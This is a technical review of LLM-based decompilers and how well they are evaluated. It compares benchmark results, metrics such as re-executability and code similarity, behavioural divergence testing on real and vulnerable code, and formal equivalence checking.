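*AutoDecompiler* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares models of the same size trained on pseudo-C and on assembly. It reports re-executability, the share of decompiled functions that compile and pass a fixed set of tests, on C translations of HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python programming exercises. At 6.7 billion parameters, the pseudo-C model averaged 79.45% and the assembly model averaged 72.86%.

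A refinement model can depend heavily on the tools that produced its input. The pseudo-C model was trained on IDA's output for programs compiled with GCC, and it scored 94.13% on HumanEval under those conditions. Its score fell to 65.25% when the researchers compiled the programs with Clang, and to 50.58% when they replaced IDA with Ghidra. A model can also carry over the decompiler's errors. When Ghidra mistakenly outputs a test for a value below −128, the input contains no direct evidence of the original test, and the model might reasonably delete the branch as unreachable.

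SK2Decompile divides refinement between two models. One turns pseudo-C into a skeleton, which is the source code with placeholders such as `var1` and `field2` in place of most names. The other replaces the placeholders with meaningful names. After ordinary training, Tan and colleagues improved the skeleton model with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to increase a numerical reward. If G is the set of placeholders in the generated skeleton and R is the set in the correct one, the reward is:

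```
0                        if the skeleton does not compile
1 + |G ∩ R| / |G ∪ R|    if it compiles
```

The fraction measures how much the two sets overlap, so the highest reward is 2. This training raised the skeleton model's re-executability on HumanEval from 62.56% to 68.84%. But computing the reward involves only compiling the code, not running it. A skeleton of the payments function with `<` instead of `>` would still earn the full 2 points, because it would compile and contain the right placeholders. Tan and colleagues considered rewarding success on tests, but judged that writing tests and recreating the environments real programs need would often take too much work.

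A third model scores how similar the naming model's code is in meaning to the original source, and the naming model's reward depends on that score. The naming model receives only the skeleton, not the pseudo-C, so it cannot detect a mistake in the skeleton, and its names will fit the mistaken code.

*Idioms* (Dramko, Le Goues and Schwartz, 2025) addresses types that programmers define themselves, such as a `struct` in C, which groups several values like the year, month and day of a date. In one example, Hex-Rays showed a structure as an array of integers. LLM4Decompile recognised the structure and called it `struct_t`, but printed no definition, so the code would not compile and a reader could not tell how its fields were laid out in memory. A separate type-recovery tool would not solve this, because its field names would not match those in the code.

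Idioms therefore predicts the function and its type definitions together, as one sequence. The model writes the function first, so it can reuse the function's field names in the type definitions. In the date example, it produced a `struct date_t` with fields from `year` to `sec`. Most functions use only some of a structure's fields, so Idioms also receives the decompiled code of neighbouring functions, starting with those that call the target function or are called by it. This context improved the prediction of complete structures by up to 63%.

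### Choosing among many candidates

A model can produce a different answer each time it runs, and a later one may be better than the first, so Decaf takes 32 samples for each function and discards those that don't compile. If a candidate compiles to the same bytes as the original function, Decaf chooses it. Otherwise a second language model, the reranker, compares each candidate's assembly with the original's and estimates whether the two are equivalent.

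Shypula and colleagues tested this on 1,000 C functions from ExeBench, compiled at O2 into stripped executables. The last column shows how much the decompiled text differs from the original source, so lower is better.

| Method | Passes the tests | Identical bytes when recompiled | Difference from source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghidra | 34.2% | 17.9% | 70.7% |
| Ghidra with added declarations | 80.3% | 40.8% | 70.7% |
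| Idioms | 26.0% | 19.1% | 62.2% |
| Decaf, one sample | 59.1% | 38.0% | 59.2% |
| Decaf, 32 samples, closest bytes | 81.1% | 70.9% | 54.8% |
| Decaf, 32 samples, reranker | 83.9% | 70.9% | 55.5% |

The paper's summary presents the result as a rise from 26.0% to 83.9%, but the lower figure is for Idioms. Much of Ghidra's output failed only because it used functions, types and global variables without declaring them. Once a modified exporter added the declarations, Ghidra passed 80.3% of the tests without a neural model (second row), which is a more informative baseline. Decaf's advantage over Ghidra in correctness is therefore under four percentage points. Decaf has a larger advantage in similarity to the original source, and it reproduces the original bytes far more often.

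Some failures may also come from the benchmark. *ExeBench-FHD* (2026) points out that ExeBench supplies only a function's own assembly, while a real executable also contains its callers and stored constants. A decompiler can fail a test because it lacks information that a reviewer would have.

Decaf relies on having the compiler that built the original program. When Shypula and colleagues recompiled the candidates with Clang instead of GCC, the reranker's score fell to 70.5% and no candidate matched the original bytes. They also used the code scanner CodeQL to check decompiled programs for known types of vulnerability, including only cases it had classified correctly in the original source. CodeQL detected only 17.6% of the vulnerabilities after decompilation with Decaf, and 0.8% with Ghidra. They suspect that Decaf did better partly because it declares the standard library functions that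 CodeQL looks for.

Mächtle and colleagues describe choosing among candidate decompilations as a hidden bottleneck. They drew 100 candidates for each function from unmodified LLM4Decompile models. On HumanEval, starting from Ghidra's pseudo-C, a randomly chosen candidate that compiled was correct 68.2% of the time, but at least one candidate was correct for 92.7% of functions. The best selection method in this setting used perplexity to pick the candidate to which the model assigned the highest probability. That candidate was correct 73.3% of the time, which closed only about a fifth of the gap.

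On ExeBench, a method that runs the candidates scored 86.3%, almost the maximum of 86.8%. However, it ranks candidates by how many of the benchmark's test assertions they satisfy, and the same tests then determine the score. An auditor has no such tests, and Mächtle and colleagues acknowledge that precise input-output pairs are rarely available in practice. The percentages also exclude the 226 of 1,000 functions for which no candidate compiled. Counting those as failures lowers 86.3% to about 67%.

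The same study tested obfuscated code. Mächtle and colleagues used a tool called Obfuscator-LLVM to apply four transformations to ExeBench functions, such as adding unreachable code and routing every step through a central loop. They trained LLM4Decompile on 287,790 of the resulting samples and tested it on 1,000 from other projects:

| Selection method | Original model | After training on obfuscated code |
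|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 58.1% | 77.1% |
| Benchmark's own tests | 79.5% | 88.8% |

The paper's headline figure is 88.8%, but a reviewer without tests could expect something closer to 77.1%, and only if the model was trained on the obfuscator's output.

### Repairing the output with feedback

Another approach is to tell the model what went wrong and let it try again. AutoDecompiler makes up to three attempts at each function. If an attempt fails, the model receives the compiler's error messages, details of the crash, or the inputs that gave wrong results. In one example, a function should have returned 3, 5 and 7 for the input 3, but the first attempt returned 3, 7 and 9. After receiving the failed test, the model corrected the formula.

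Liu and colleagues taught the model to use this feedback through reinforcement learning. The main part of the reward is −1 for code that does not compile, −0.6 for a crash or timeout, −0.3 for wrong output and 1 for passing every test. Smaller terms reward valid C and similarity to the source's structure and data flow, and a penalty applies when a revision makes the code worse. Unlike SK2Decompile's reward, this one would usually penalise a reversed comparison.

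After this training, re-executability of the 6.7-billion-parameter model that reads pseudo-C rose from 72.78% to 94.13% on HumanEval, but only from 62.23% to 64.77% on MBPP, with three attempts allowed both before and after. These scores may be inflated because the feedback includes the expected outputs, and Liu and colleagues do not describe a separate set of tests for the final score. If the same tests are used for both feedback and scoring, a model can pass by fixing the cases it has been shown.

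*Constraint-Guided Multi-Agent Decompilation for Executable Binary Recovery* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the repairs among several agents. The system checks that the decompiled code is valid C, then that GCC can compile it, and finally that it passes tests written by a language model. When a check fails, a specialised agent tries to fix the problem. The system doesn't need an existing test suite, but its tests cover only the inputs that the model included.

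Several systems test decompiled code against the original executable, the auditor's one source of correct answers. *PCodeTrans* inserts each recompiled function into the original program, where it runs with the real global data and surrounding code. It then traces differences in behaviour and returns them to the model. CHISEL generates its own inputs and runs both versions on them. If the original might be malicious, it must run in isolation.

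*Revisiting Re-executability* (Hu, Wang and Leach, 2026) introduces SymDec, which uses symbolic execution to search for inputs on which the original program and its decompiled version differ, much as D-Helix does for classical decompilers. SymDec runs both programs on each input it finds to confirm the difference, then gives the result to the model. In one of the paper's examples, a function checks whether a request fits inside a buffer. The decompiled version adds an offset and a length as 32-bit numbers, and for some values the sum wraps around to zero, so the function accepts a request that the original would reject. A reviewer reading the decompiled version would report a serious vulnerability that the executable does not have.

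Hu and colleagues tested SymDec on 120 functions compiled in eight ways. Of the candidates that passed all ten supplied tests, 4.5% still behaved differently from the original on some other input, while random testing found differences in only 2.4%. SymDec should also detect if a decompiler dropped the planted condition from the payments function. But the search may run out of time, and it covers only the memory and outside functions that SymDec models. Finding no difference therefore does not prove the two versions are equivalent.

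### General-purpose agents

General coding agents can run a similar loop without special training in decompilation. Liu and colleagues compared two of them with the models they are built on. The table gives re-executability:

| | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, from assembly | 60.06% | 55.78% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 | 66.34% | 51.86% |
| DeepSeek-V4, from pseudo-C | 71.95% | 60.73% |
| DeepSeek Harness with DeepSeek-V4 | 93.75% | 60.87% |

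The agents' tools helped greatly in one case and slightly in another, but on MBPP they had little effect or made results worse. Stronger models have appeared since, so the pattern matters more than the exact percentages.

An agent can also operate the decompiler. Ghidra and IDA both accept scripts, so an agent can list a program's functions, decompile one, follow its calls, correct a type and decompile it again. It can also look up stored text and global data that a model working on one isolated function never receives. But when the agent renames a function, the new name appears in the pseudo-C wherever the program calls that function. A later reader, or the agent itself, may mistake the agent's guess for a name the decompiler found in the executable.

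The most demanding use of agents is matching decompilation, in which the recovered source must compile to exactly the same bytes as the original. *Matching Decompilation as a Verifier-Guided Task for Human-Centered Coding Agents* describes a system that gives agents a fixed compiler and a tool for comparing compiled files, while people supervise style and legal questions. An exact match is very strong evidence that the recovered source behaves like the original, and a reviewer can check it without trusting the agent. However, it doesn't show that the names are right, because a function that adds up `temperatures` can compile to the same bytes as one that adds up `payments`.

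### What the output recovers and what it guesses

*A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (2026) makes a similar distinction. The executable constrains fairly tightly how instructions and control flow can be recovered, but compilation partly or wholly discards names and many types. The table applies this distinction to a neural decompiler's output for a stripped program.

| Part of the output | Evidence in the executable | Would recompiling expose an error? |
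|---|---|---|
| Constants, arithmetic, comparisons | The instructions | Usually |
| Branches and loops | The jumps | Usually, but not a `for` printed as a `while` |
| Size and sign of numbers | Widths of memory accesses, signed or unsigned jumps | Often |
| Structures and their fields | Distances between memory accesses | Sometimes |
| Names | Imported library functions and stored text give hints | No |
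| Comments | None | No |

A neural decompiler predicts everything in the first column, even the parts with good evidence, and readers can't tell from the printed code which tokens are well supported and which are guesses. A classical decompiler at least marks many gaps with placeholders such as `param_1`.

Mächtle and colleagues measured which tokens are hardest to predict by giving LLM4Decompile the correct source up to each point and checking its first choice for the next token. The model's first choice was correct for 88.5% of brackets and other punctuation, 87.8% of constants and text, 87.4% of operators and 76.3% of names. The figure for names probably overstates the model's ability, because it can copy names that have already appeared in the correct source. The errors on operators also matter, because one wrong operator can change what a function does.

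Decompiled code can have misleading names even when it behaves correctly. In Decaf's factoring example, the original function was called `createDimensions` and took an array and a size. Decaf's preferred version behaves correctly, but it is called `get_shape` and stores the result in an `image_t` with columns and rows. Nothing in the original source mentions images. A reviewer who trusted the names might conclude that the program processes images and look for vulnerabilities in how it reads them.

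Mächtle and colleagues also decompiled a function from Mirai, malware that infects internet-connected devices. The function decrypts an entry in a table of hidden text, and its only parameter is the entry's number, `id`. The model trained on obfuscated code named this parameter `fd`, the usual C name for an open file. Its output scored highest of the three decompilations on CodeBLEU, which measures similarity to the original source (27.0, against 11.3 for Ghidra), but it got the table's layout wrong. In Ghidra's output, each entry starts with a pointer to the encrypted text, and the text's length comes eight bytes later. The model's version takes the length from the start of the entry and decrypts the entry's own bytes, so it would corrupt the table instead of revealing the text.

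An analyst could still learn the encryption scheme from that version, because the four steps that combine the text with the key are correct. The analyst would need Ghidra's less readable output for anything that depends on which data the function changes. A reviewer can also replace every predicted name with a placeholder and see whether the conclusion still follows from the code.

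## How accurate are the tools, and what do the benchmarks measure?

For the Mirai function, the decompilation that most resembled the original source was the one that would have corrupted the table. Resemblance is one of many things researchers measure. *SoK: Are LLMs Reliable at Source Code Recovery?* (Kohli, Lee and colleagues, 2026) counts 53 measures in 22 papers on neural decompilation. The common measures all miss some errors that would mislead an auditor.

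### Similarity to the source text

Edit similarity is the simplest text measure. It starts from the edit distance, the smallest number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another:

```
edit similarity = 1 - (edit distance) / (length of the longer text)
```

The line `if (payments[i] > limit)` in the payments function has 24 characters. If a decompiler reverses the comparison, only one character changes and the line scores 0.96, although the function now adds up the wrong payments. If the decompiler gets the comparison right but writes `values` instead of `payments`, the line scores 0.79.

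CodeBLEU combines four similarity scores, based on short runs of words, the same runs with extra weight on keywords, the syntax tree, and the flow of data between variables. The last two depend less on names. But reversing a comparison in the code doesn't change the data flow, so CodeBLEU can miss that error too.

Training can also make a model's output more similar to the source but less often correct. In *Decompile-Bench*, Tan, Tian and colleagues (2025) collected 100 million pairs of compiled functions and source from GitHub projects, then discarded 98% of them, mostly library code and duplicates. They trained a small LLM4Decompile model separately on equal-sized samples of the raw and filtered pairs. On MBPP, training on the raw pairs raised edit similarity from 40.4% to 42.1% but lowered the share of functions that passed their tests from 20.5% to 18.2%. Training on the filtered pairs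 raised both figures, to 49.3% and 24.9%.

### Compiling and passing tests

Recompilability is the share of decompiled functions that compile again. It is easy to measure, but compilers accept a lot of incorrect code. In one case from *DecompileBench* (Gao, Cui and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o-mini replaced a call to `xmlSAX2ErrMemory` with a call to a nonexistent function, `handle_xml_memory_error`. The compiler only issued a warning, because a shared library may refer to functions defined elsewhere, so the output counted as a success until the program ran.

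A function can also compile alone and still not fit the code that calls it. GPT-4o once removed a floating-point parameter that a function did not seem to use, although its callers would still have passed one. Kohli and colleagues therefore distinguish functions that compile alone (RC) from those that compile together with their caller (RCI) and those that also pass their tests (RE, or re-executability). Each group contains the next:

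```
RE ≤ RCI ≤ RC
```

In tests, models were better at producing code that compiles than at recovering a function's signature (its name, parameters and return type). Papers that report only the compilation rate obscure this problem.

Ideally, re-executability would require the original function s and the decompiled function d to agree on every possible input:

```
s(x) = d(x)   for every x in X
```

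In practice, researchers replace X with a small set of tests. A payments function that uses `>=` instead of `>` passes every test in which no payment equals the limit.

Scores also depend heavily on how researchers prepare the output for compilation. Ghidra passed 13.6% of HumanEval in Decompile-Bench, averaged over four optimisation levels, but 81% in a 2026 study described below. Missing declarations probably explain much of the gap, as they did for Ghidra's low score in the Decaf experiments. Re-executability scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers used the same setup.

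### Running decompiled functions inside real programs

Most real functions come without tests, so Gao and colleagues judged decompiled functions by coverage equivalence. They took 23,400 functions from 130 projects in OSS-Fuzz, a service that continuously tests open-source software on generated inputs. They put each decompiled function back into its program, ran the program on saved inputs, and counted how often each branch went each way. The decompilation passed if the counts were the same as with the original function.

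This method runs a function on realistic data, including global variables that a small test would leave out, but it records branches and not values. A payments function that returned twice the correct total would pass unless a later branch depended on the total.

The table gives percentages of all functions, so a function that failed to compile counts as a failure throughout. The two GPT models rewrote Hex-Rays' output. MLM is a commercial model built for decompilation.

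| | Compiled | Equivalent, average | Equivalent at O0 | Equivalent at O3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex-Rays | 58.3 | 41.8 | 52.3 | 36.1 |
| Ghidra | 41.3 | 27.8 | 37.4 | 24.1 |
| GPT-4o | 55.9 | 34.6 | 41.0 | 31.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.2 | 25.4 | 29.6 | 21.0 |
| MLM | 31.9 | 20.0 | 21.6 | 19.1 |
| LLM4Decompile | 26.4 | 16.4 | 19.2 | 15.0 |

Output from GPT-4o-mini and Hex-Rays compiled almost equally often, but about 72% of the Hex-Rays functions that compiled were equivalent to the originals, compared with 44% for GPT-4o-mini. The models date from 2024 and received no error messages, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest, though the gap between compiling and behaving correctly has lasted longer.

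### Readability

The Relative Readability Index (R2I) scores code by features of its syntax tree. The score is relative, so it depends on which other decompilers are in the comparison. One LLM4Decompile model scored 74.4 on HumanEval when Tan and colleagues compared it with Ghidra, IDA and others, and 54.6 when they compared it with variants of itself.

Researchers also use language models to judge quality. Gao and colleagues had Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B compare pairs of decompilations with the original source on 12 points, such as the meaning of names and the clarity of control flow, and converted the wins into chess-style Elo ratings. MLM averaged 1,581 and Hex-Rays 1,162, although MLM's output was equivalent to the original less than half as often as Hex-Rays's. Two people checked the model's judgments on only 30 samples. Their agreement with the model had a Cohen's kappa of 0.778, where 0 means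 no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

Readable decompiled code helps an auditor, but if it behaves differently from the original binary, it can do more harm than clumsy code because the auditor has less reason to doubt it.

### Replaying the original's inputs

*When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (Liu, Raff and Micinski, 2026) introduces a stricter test called Decompile-Diverge. For each original function, the test generates a small driver program that passes inputs to the function. It then runs AFL++, a fuzzer that repeatedly alters inputs and keeps those that reach new code. It fixes the inputs before using any decompiler's output.

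Decompile-Diverge then compiles the decompiled function and runs it on the same inputs. It uses one build with AddressSanitizer, a tool that stops a program when it misuses memory, to detect crashes and hangs. It uses a second build to compare the return value, the bytes written and the program's writable global variables after each version runs. Addresses can change between builds, so the comparison masks pointers and leaves out the heap, stack and registers.

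A function is matched if the two versions agree on every tested input, and a divergence if they differ on at least one. Because the inputs are a sample, matched rates are upper bounds on true agreement and divergence rates are lower bounds on true divergence. On average, the inputs covered 98% of lines in HumanEval functions, 90% in functions from GitHub libraries, and 84% in functions with known vulnerabilities.

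A function called `decode6`, from ExeBench, shows what this can catch. It converts a position `v` into coordinates on a grid that is divided into bands six columns wide, with a narrower band at the end. With clearer names, the original amounts to this:

```c
w = 6;
band = v / (6 * height);
last = (width - 4) / 6;
if (band >= last) {
    band = last;
    w = width - 6 * last;
}
rest = v - 6 * height * band;
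*x = 6 * band + rest % w;
*y = height - 1 - rest / w;
```

For a position of 100 on a grid 16 wide and 8 high, `band` and `last` are both 2, so `w` becomes 4. The remainder is 100 − 96 = 4, and the function returns x = 12 and y = 6.

SK2Decompile's version used one variable for both the fixed 6 and the changing width `w`, so in the last three lines it multiplied by 4 instead of 6. This made the remainder 100 − 64 = 36 and gave x = 8 and y = −2, which is off the grid. The mistake affects only the last band, because `w` is 6 in all the others. None of ExeBench's ten tests for `decode6` reaches that band, so the code passed all ten, but it matched the original on 70 of 100 generated inputs.

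LLM4Decompile also passed all ten tests, but matched on only 66 of the 100 inputs. It had replaced the condition `band >= last` with `v >= last * height * 6`. The two conditions are equivalent in ordinary arithmetic, but a 64-bit signed integer cannot exceed about 9.2 × 10^18. On a grid 10^10 wide and 10^9 high, the product is about 10^19, so it wraps to a negative number and the function wrongly chooses the last band. Ghidra and Hex-Rays kept the original operations and matched on all 100 inputs.

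SK2Decompile's error is more serious because it occurs on a small, ordinary grid, while LLM4Decompile's occurs at sizes that the real program may never use. Both count as divergences, but an auditor can't simply ignore LLM4Decompile's kind of error, because it adds an overflow that the executable does not have, as in the SymDec example.

Liu and colleagues tested nine configurations of neural decompilers, plus raw Ghidra and Hex-Rays. Across HumanEval, ExeBench and MBPP, 12,133 outputs passed every supplied test, but 4.9% of those diverged on the generated inputs, close to the 4.5% that SymDec found by a different method. More than three-quarters of the divergences in Liu and colleagues' tests changed a result without causing a crash. Of Nova's passing outputs on HumanEval, 13% diverged.

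Generated inputs also miss some errors, so a careful evaluation would use both generated inputs and supplied tests. Of 15,379 outputs tested both ways, 1.2% failed a supplied test but matched on every generated input.

### When real code compiles more often but behaves worse

The differences were larger on real code. The study used 291 functions from GitHub libraries and 287 from the public record of known vulnerabilities (CVE). The table gives percentages of those totals. "Crash lost" (the study's term is "crash absence") means that an input known to crash the vulnerable function did not crash the decompiled version.

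| | GitHub: compiled | GitHub: matched | Vulnerable: compiled | Vulnerable: matched | Vulnerable: crash lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghidra | 75 | 74 | 30 | 27 | 0 |
| Hex-Rays | 81 | 78 | 23 | 19 | 1 |
| LLM4Decompile | 90 | 62 | 64 | 38 | 9 |
| SK2Decompile | 41 | 32 | 11 | 7 | 2 |
| DeGPT-Qwen | 74 | 69 | 30 | 27 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2, from pseudo-C | 80 | 71 | 31 | 25 | 3 |
| GLM-5.2, from assembly | 41 | 28 | 23 | 8 | 4 |
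| Nova | 11 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 2 |

LLM4Decompile started from Ghidra's output and raised the share of GitHub functions that compiled from 75% to 90%, but the share that matched the original's behaviour fell from 74% to 62%. Of the functions that compiled, about 98% matched for Ghidra and 68% for LLM4Decompile. LLM4Decompile would therefore rank above Ghidra on a benchmark that measures recompilability and below it on one that measures behaviour.

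The neural model produced a matching version of 42 functions that Ghidra got wrong or could not make compile, but it failed to match 77 that Ghidra got right. When both tools' versions of a function compile, an auditor could compare them and investigate any disagreement instead of choosing one tool.

For vulnerable functions, LLM4Decompile raised the number that compiled from Ghidra's 85 to 183, and the number that matched also rose. But the known crash disappeared from 25 of the 183, or 8.7% of all 287 functions. It disappeared from none of Ghidra's 85, where LLM4Decompile's rate would lead us to expect about 12 losses.

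These 25 cases matter most to an auditor because nothing prompts a second look. A reviewer can check a false vulnerability added by the decompiler by trying to trigger it in the executable, but has nothing to try when the decompiler removes a real one. Fuzzing the decompiled code will find no crash, and reading it may show a length check that the executable lacks, so the reviewer could approve a program that is still vulnerable.

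The experiment measured how the recompiled code behaved, not whether people or models noticed the flaw when reading it. A flaw could still be visible in the text even if the recompiled code no longer crashed. The flaws were also accidental and of a kind that causes crashes, which backdoors usually don't. Later sections cover tests with planted faults.

### Where the changes come from

Liu and colleagues attribute many of the divergences to how neural decompilers fill in missing information. A classical decompiler might write `*(_DWORD *)(a1 + 40)` for the four bytes starting 40 bytes past the address in `a1`, which is hard to read but accurate. To turn this into normal C, a model has to supply a structure, a field name and a type. If it guesses the wrong field width or position, the code reads different bytes from the original.

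Of Ghidra's compilation failures, 43% involved one of its own visible placeholders. For most of the specialised neural models, between 42% and 72% of failures involved an invented name, one that appeared in neither the input nor the original source. The compiler catches these errors, but an invented name that compiles can change the program's behaviour without warning.

On the GitHub functions, 53% of compiled outputs with an invented field, type or function call diverged, compared with 20% of those without one. The difference remained among functions of similar length. Harder functions may lead models both to invent names and to make other mistakes, so the figures don't prove that the inventions caused the divergences. In a manual check, only 12% of the flagged names were pure fabrications. The rest renamed or replaced something real, often by calling a standard library function instead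 of one of the project's own macros. Inventions also don't explain every divergence. For example, two models got `decode6` wrong even though it uses only plain integers.

DeGPT-Qwen is the main evidence that a language model need not have this effect. It is DeGPT run with a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B, and it edits Ghidra's pseudo-C in place instead of rewriting the function. It removed only 16% of Ghidra's placeholders and almost never invented a field or type. On the vulnerable functions, its output compiled and matched as often as Ghidra's and lost no crashes. On GitHub, 7% of its compiled functions diverged. Its disadvantages are that no more of its functions compiled than Ghidra's and that the reader still has to work out most of the placeholders.

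How much a system rewrites therefore seems to matter at least as much as whether it uses a language model. For example, among the GitHub functions that compiled, the general-purpose model GLM-5.2 diverged on 10% when it refined pseudo-C and on about a third when it worked from assembly.

Most of the systems in the study are small models trained for decompilation. None was a leading commercial model working as an agent with the executable available to test against, so the percentages should not be applied to such agents. The method can still be used on them, because it needs only the original function and a compiler. An auditor without the source would have to run the original machine code instead. The next section includes results for one stronger model, GPT-5.5.

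### Other processors, optimisation levels and languages

Most studies use C programs compiled for 64-bit Intel-type processors. Kohli and colleagues compiled 500 ExeBench functions for nine types of processor at five optimisation levels, with and without symbols. They tested eight neural decompiler configurations on the resulting 45,000 samples. The systems that can use any general-purpose model all used Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters. The figures below are average percentages.

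| | Compiles with its caller | Passes tests | Identical bytes when recompiled | Edit similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent4Decompile | 64 | 58 | 22 | 25 |
| FidelityGPT | 47 | 35 | 17 | 39 |
| SK2Decompile | 53 | 33 | 19 | 42 |
| LLM4Decompile, from pseudo-C | 42 | 26 | 14 | 40 |
| DeGPT | 30 | 25 | 10 | 34 |
| SCCDEC, from assembly | 18 | 7 | 6 | 24 |
| LLM4Decompile, from assembly | 14 | 5 | 4 | 23 |
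| Nova, from assembly | 9 | 3 | 3 | 18 |

Agent4Decompile, which divides repairs among several agents, passed the tests most often by a wide margin, but ranking the systems by edit similarity to the source would have put it near the bottom. It had the lowest similarity of the five systems that read pseudo-C, partly because its repairs add code that makes the function compile but was not in the source.

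The models that read assembly had mostly learned one processor's instructions. LLM4Decompile's assembly version passed 22% of tests on 64-bit Intel-type processors but no more than 5% on 32-bit Intel-type, 64-bit ARM or RISC-V processors. The models that read pseudo-C lost less accuracy on other processors, because pseudo-C looks much the same whatever the processor. Every system did worse on Thumb-2, a compact instruction set common in small ARM devices, where even Agent4Decompile passed only 41% of tests.

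Results declined steadily from O0 to O3. Removing symbols had little effect on the correctness of the best systems. Performance outside C was much weaker. For this part, Claude Fable 5.1 translated 50 of the C functions into five other languages, and the researchers checked the translations with the original tests. Gemma 4 then received Ghidra's pseudo-C and one round of compiler errors. It tried to recover each program both in its own language and in C:

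| Original language | Passes tests in its own language | Passes tests in C |
|---|---|---|
| C | 59% | 59% |
| Fortran | 11% | 29% |
| C++ | 12% | 27% |
| Ada | 1% | 13% |
| Rust | 1% | 10% |

C had the advantage for every language except Go, for which the model scored 16% in Go itself. Go and Rust executables contain a lot of supporting code, such as array bounds checks, that the model failed to translate into plain C.

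Between 80% and 88% of the C++ and Rust outputs compiled but had the wrong signature, so the test program could not call them, though their logic may have been right. For Fortran, 82% of the outputs ran but gave wrong results, which is worse for an auditor because a wrong signature is usually easy to notice. The test functions were also short and translated from C. Programs written in Rust or Go from the start are likely to use more of the features that make those languages hard to decompile.

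### How much comes from the names

Removing symbols made little difference in that study, but names can matter far more when a model is poor at interpreting the code. *Evaluating Neural Decompilation of Dart AOT Binaries* (Abualazm, Aboelhassan and Wassal, 2026) tested a model with 8 billion parameters on 154 tasks based on HumanEval, using Dart, a language for mobile apps. The model received each function's instructions, names and types, and generated ten candidates per task. At least one candidate passed for 42 tasks. Without the meaningful names and related clues, but with the instructions and types, that number fell to 7.

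So most of the successes depended on clues such as the function's name. A model given a HumanEval function's name can often write a suitable function without using the machine code. Recompilability did not reveal the problem. When the names were removed, the share of candidates that compiled rose from 77% to 85%, while the share that passed fell from 17.7% to 0.7%. Anyone using a benchmark to predict how a tool will do on stripped executables should check whether the benchmark supplied real names.

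The same researchers tested how well the cheaper measures predict correctness. They used pass@k, which estimates the chance that at least one of k candidates passes. If c of n candidates passed, then:

```
pass@k = 1 - C(n - c, k) / C(n, k)
```

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If two of ten candidates pass, pass@5 is about 0.78.

They trained the model three times and scored the same candidates by every measure. The rank correlation between a task's best CodeBLEU score and its pass@10 was 0.22 to 0.25, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The correlation between compilation and pass@10 was 0.07 to 0.08. Only 21% to 23% of the candidates that compiled also passed the tests.

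Twelve of the benchmark's 154 reference solutions failed their own tests, so a perfect decompilation of those functions would have counted as wrong. Single runs were also unreliable. On another set of 174 tasks, a different model solved an average of 4.8 per run. Over five runs, it solved 15 tasks at least once but only one every time. These models were weak and were tested on a language that few decompilers support, so the correlations may be different for better models.

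### Commercial models

In June 2025, Pelayo-Benedet and colleagues tested five commercial models on 306 ExeBench functions compiled without optimisation. They ran each model ten times on four forms of each function, from assembly up to Binary Ninja's highest-level IR. The table shows the share of attempts that passed all ten tests.

| | From assembly | From the highest-level IR |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.8% | 67.4% |
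| GPT-4.1 | 65.3% | 63.7% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 57.0% | 56.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.7% | 32.8% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 13.7% | 44.1% |

The two smallest models depended on a classical decompiler's output, while the larger ones did at least as well without it. This seems to conflict with the advantage of pseudo-C in the study of 45,000 samples, but most of the models that read assembly in that study were small and trained on one type of processor. This test also used unoptimised code, whose assembly follows the source closely, and the models may have seen ExeBench's source code during training.

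The number of branches in a function said little about how hard it was to decompile. Halstead measures, which count operators and the values they act on, predicted difficulty much better. One of them, Halstead difficulty, is:

```
D = (n1 / 2) * (N2 / n2)
```

Here n1 is the number of different operators, n2 is the number of different operands (such as variables and constants), and N2 is the total number of times operands appear. A function scores high if it uses many kinds of operation and reuses the same variables often. Halstead effort multiplies this score by a measure of the function's size. GPT-4.1 succeeded on about 86% of attempts in the tenth of functions with the lowest effort and 11% in the tenth with the highest. An average over mostly simple functions is therefore a poor guide to success on complicated ones, where an auditor is most likely to need help.

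Only 3% to 9% of attempts passed some tests but not all, and Pelayo-Benedet and colleagues concluded that models tend to recover a function completely or fail completely. The `decode6` example suggests another explanation. Its ten tests all used small numbers and took the same branch, so a version with an error elsewhere passed all of them. If a function's tests closely resemble one another, even a partly correct decompilation will tend to pass all of them or none.

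## Can a decompilation be shown to match the executable?

A decompiled function that passes every test may still be wrong on an input nobody tried. To rule this out, a reviewer needs an argument that covers all inputs. An automatic checker can sometimes supply one, and a few lifters and decompilers come with mathematical proofs. A reviewer can also recompile the decompiled source and check whether the result matches the original bytes.

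### Why no checker can settle every case

Two functions are equivalent if, for every input, they return the same value and have the same effects on anything outside them, such as shared memory and files. Testing every input is infeasible even for the payments function, because ten payments and a limit, each 32 bits, can take 2^352 combinations of values, or about 10^106.

A checker can reason about many inputs together, but no program can decide equivalence in every case. Suppose somebody had written a checker that always finished with the right answer. Take any program P that prints nothing, and compare these two functions:

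```c
int f(void) { run_P(); return 1; }
int g(void) { for (;;) {} }        /* runs forever */
```

If P never finishes, both functions run forever and are equivalent. If P does finish, `f` returns 1 and the functions are not equivalent. The checker would therefore show whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that. Real computers have finite memory, which removes this obstacle in theory but rarely in practice.

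Every checker that always gives an answer must therefore be wrong in some cases. A sound checker never accepts a wrong translation, and a complete one never rejects a right one. Testing is complete but unsound, because a failed test proves that two functions differ, while a passed test proves very little. Auditors usually need soundness more, because rejecting a correct decompilation means some extra reading, while accepting a wrong one means auditing a different program.

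Neural decompilers make mistakes, so nobody can prove one correct as a whole, but each output can still be checked separately. This is called translation validation, and compiler developers use it to check optimisations. Alive2, for example, compares LLVM code before and after an optimisation. It is unsound because it follows loops for only a limited number of iterations, but it still finds many faulty optimisations.

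### How Faultless compares two functions

*Faultless* (Dramko, Le Goues and Schwartz, 2026) applies translation validation to neural decompilers. Its checker takes two C functions, typically a neural decompiler's version and the classical decompiler's pseudo-C, and reports either that they are equivalent or that it could not show this. The only other information it needs from the program is the definitions of the types involved, so a reviewer can check one function without decompiling the rest of the program.

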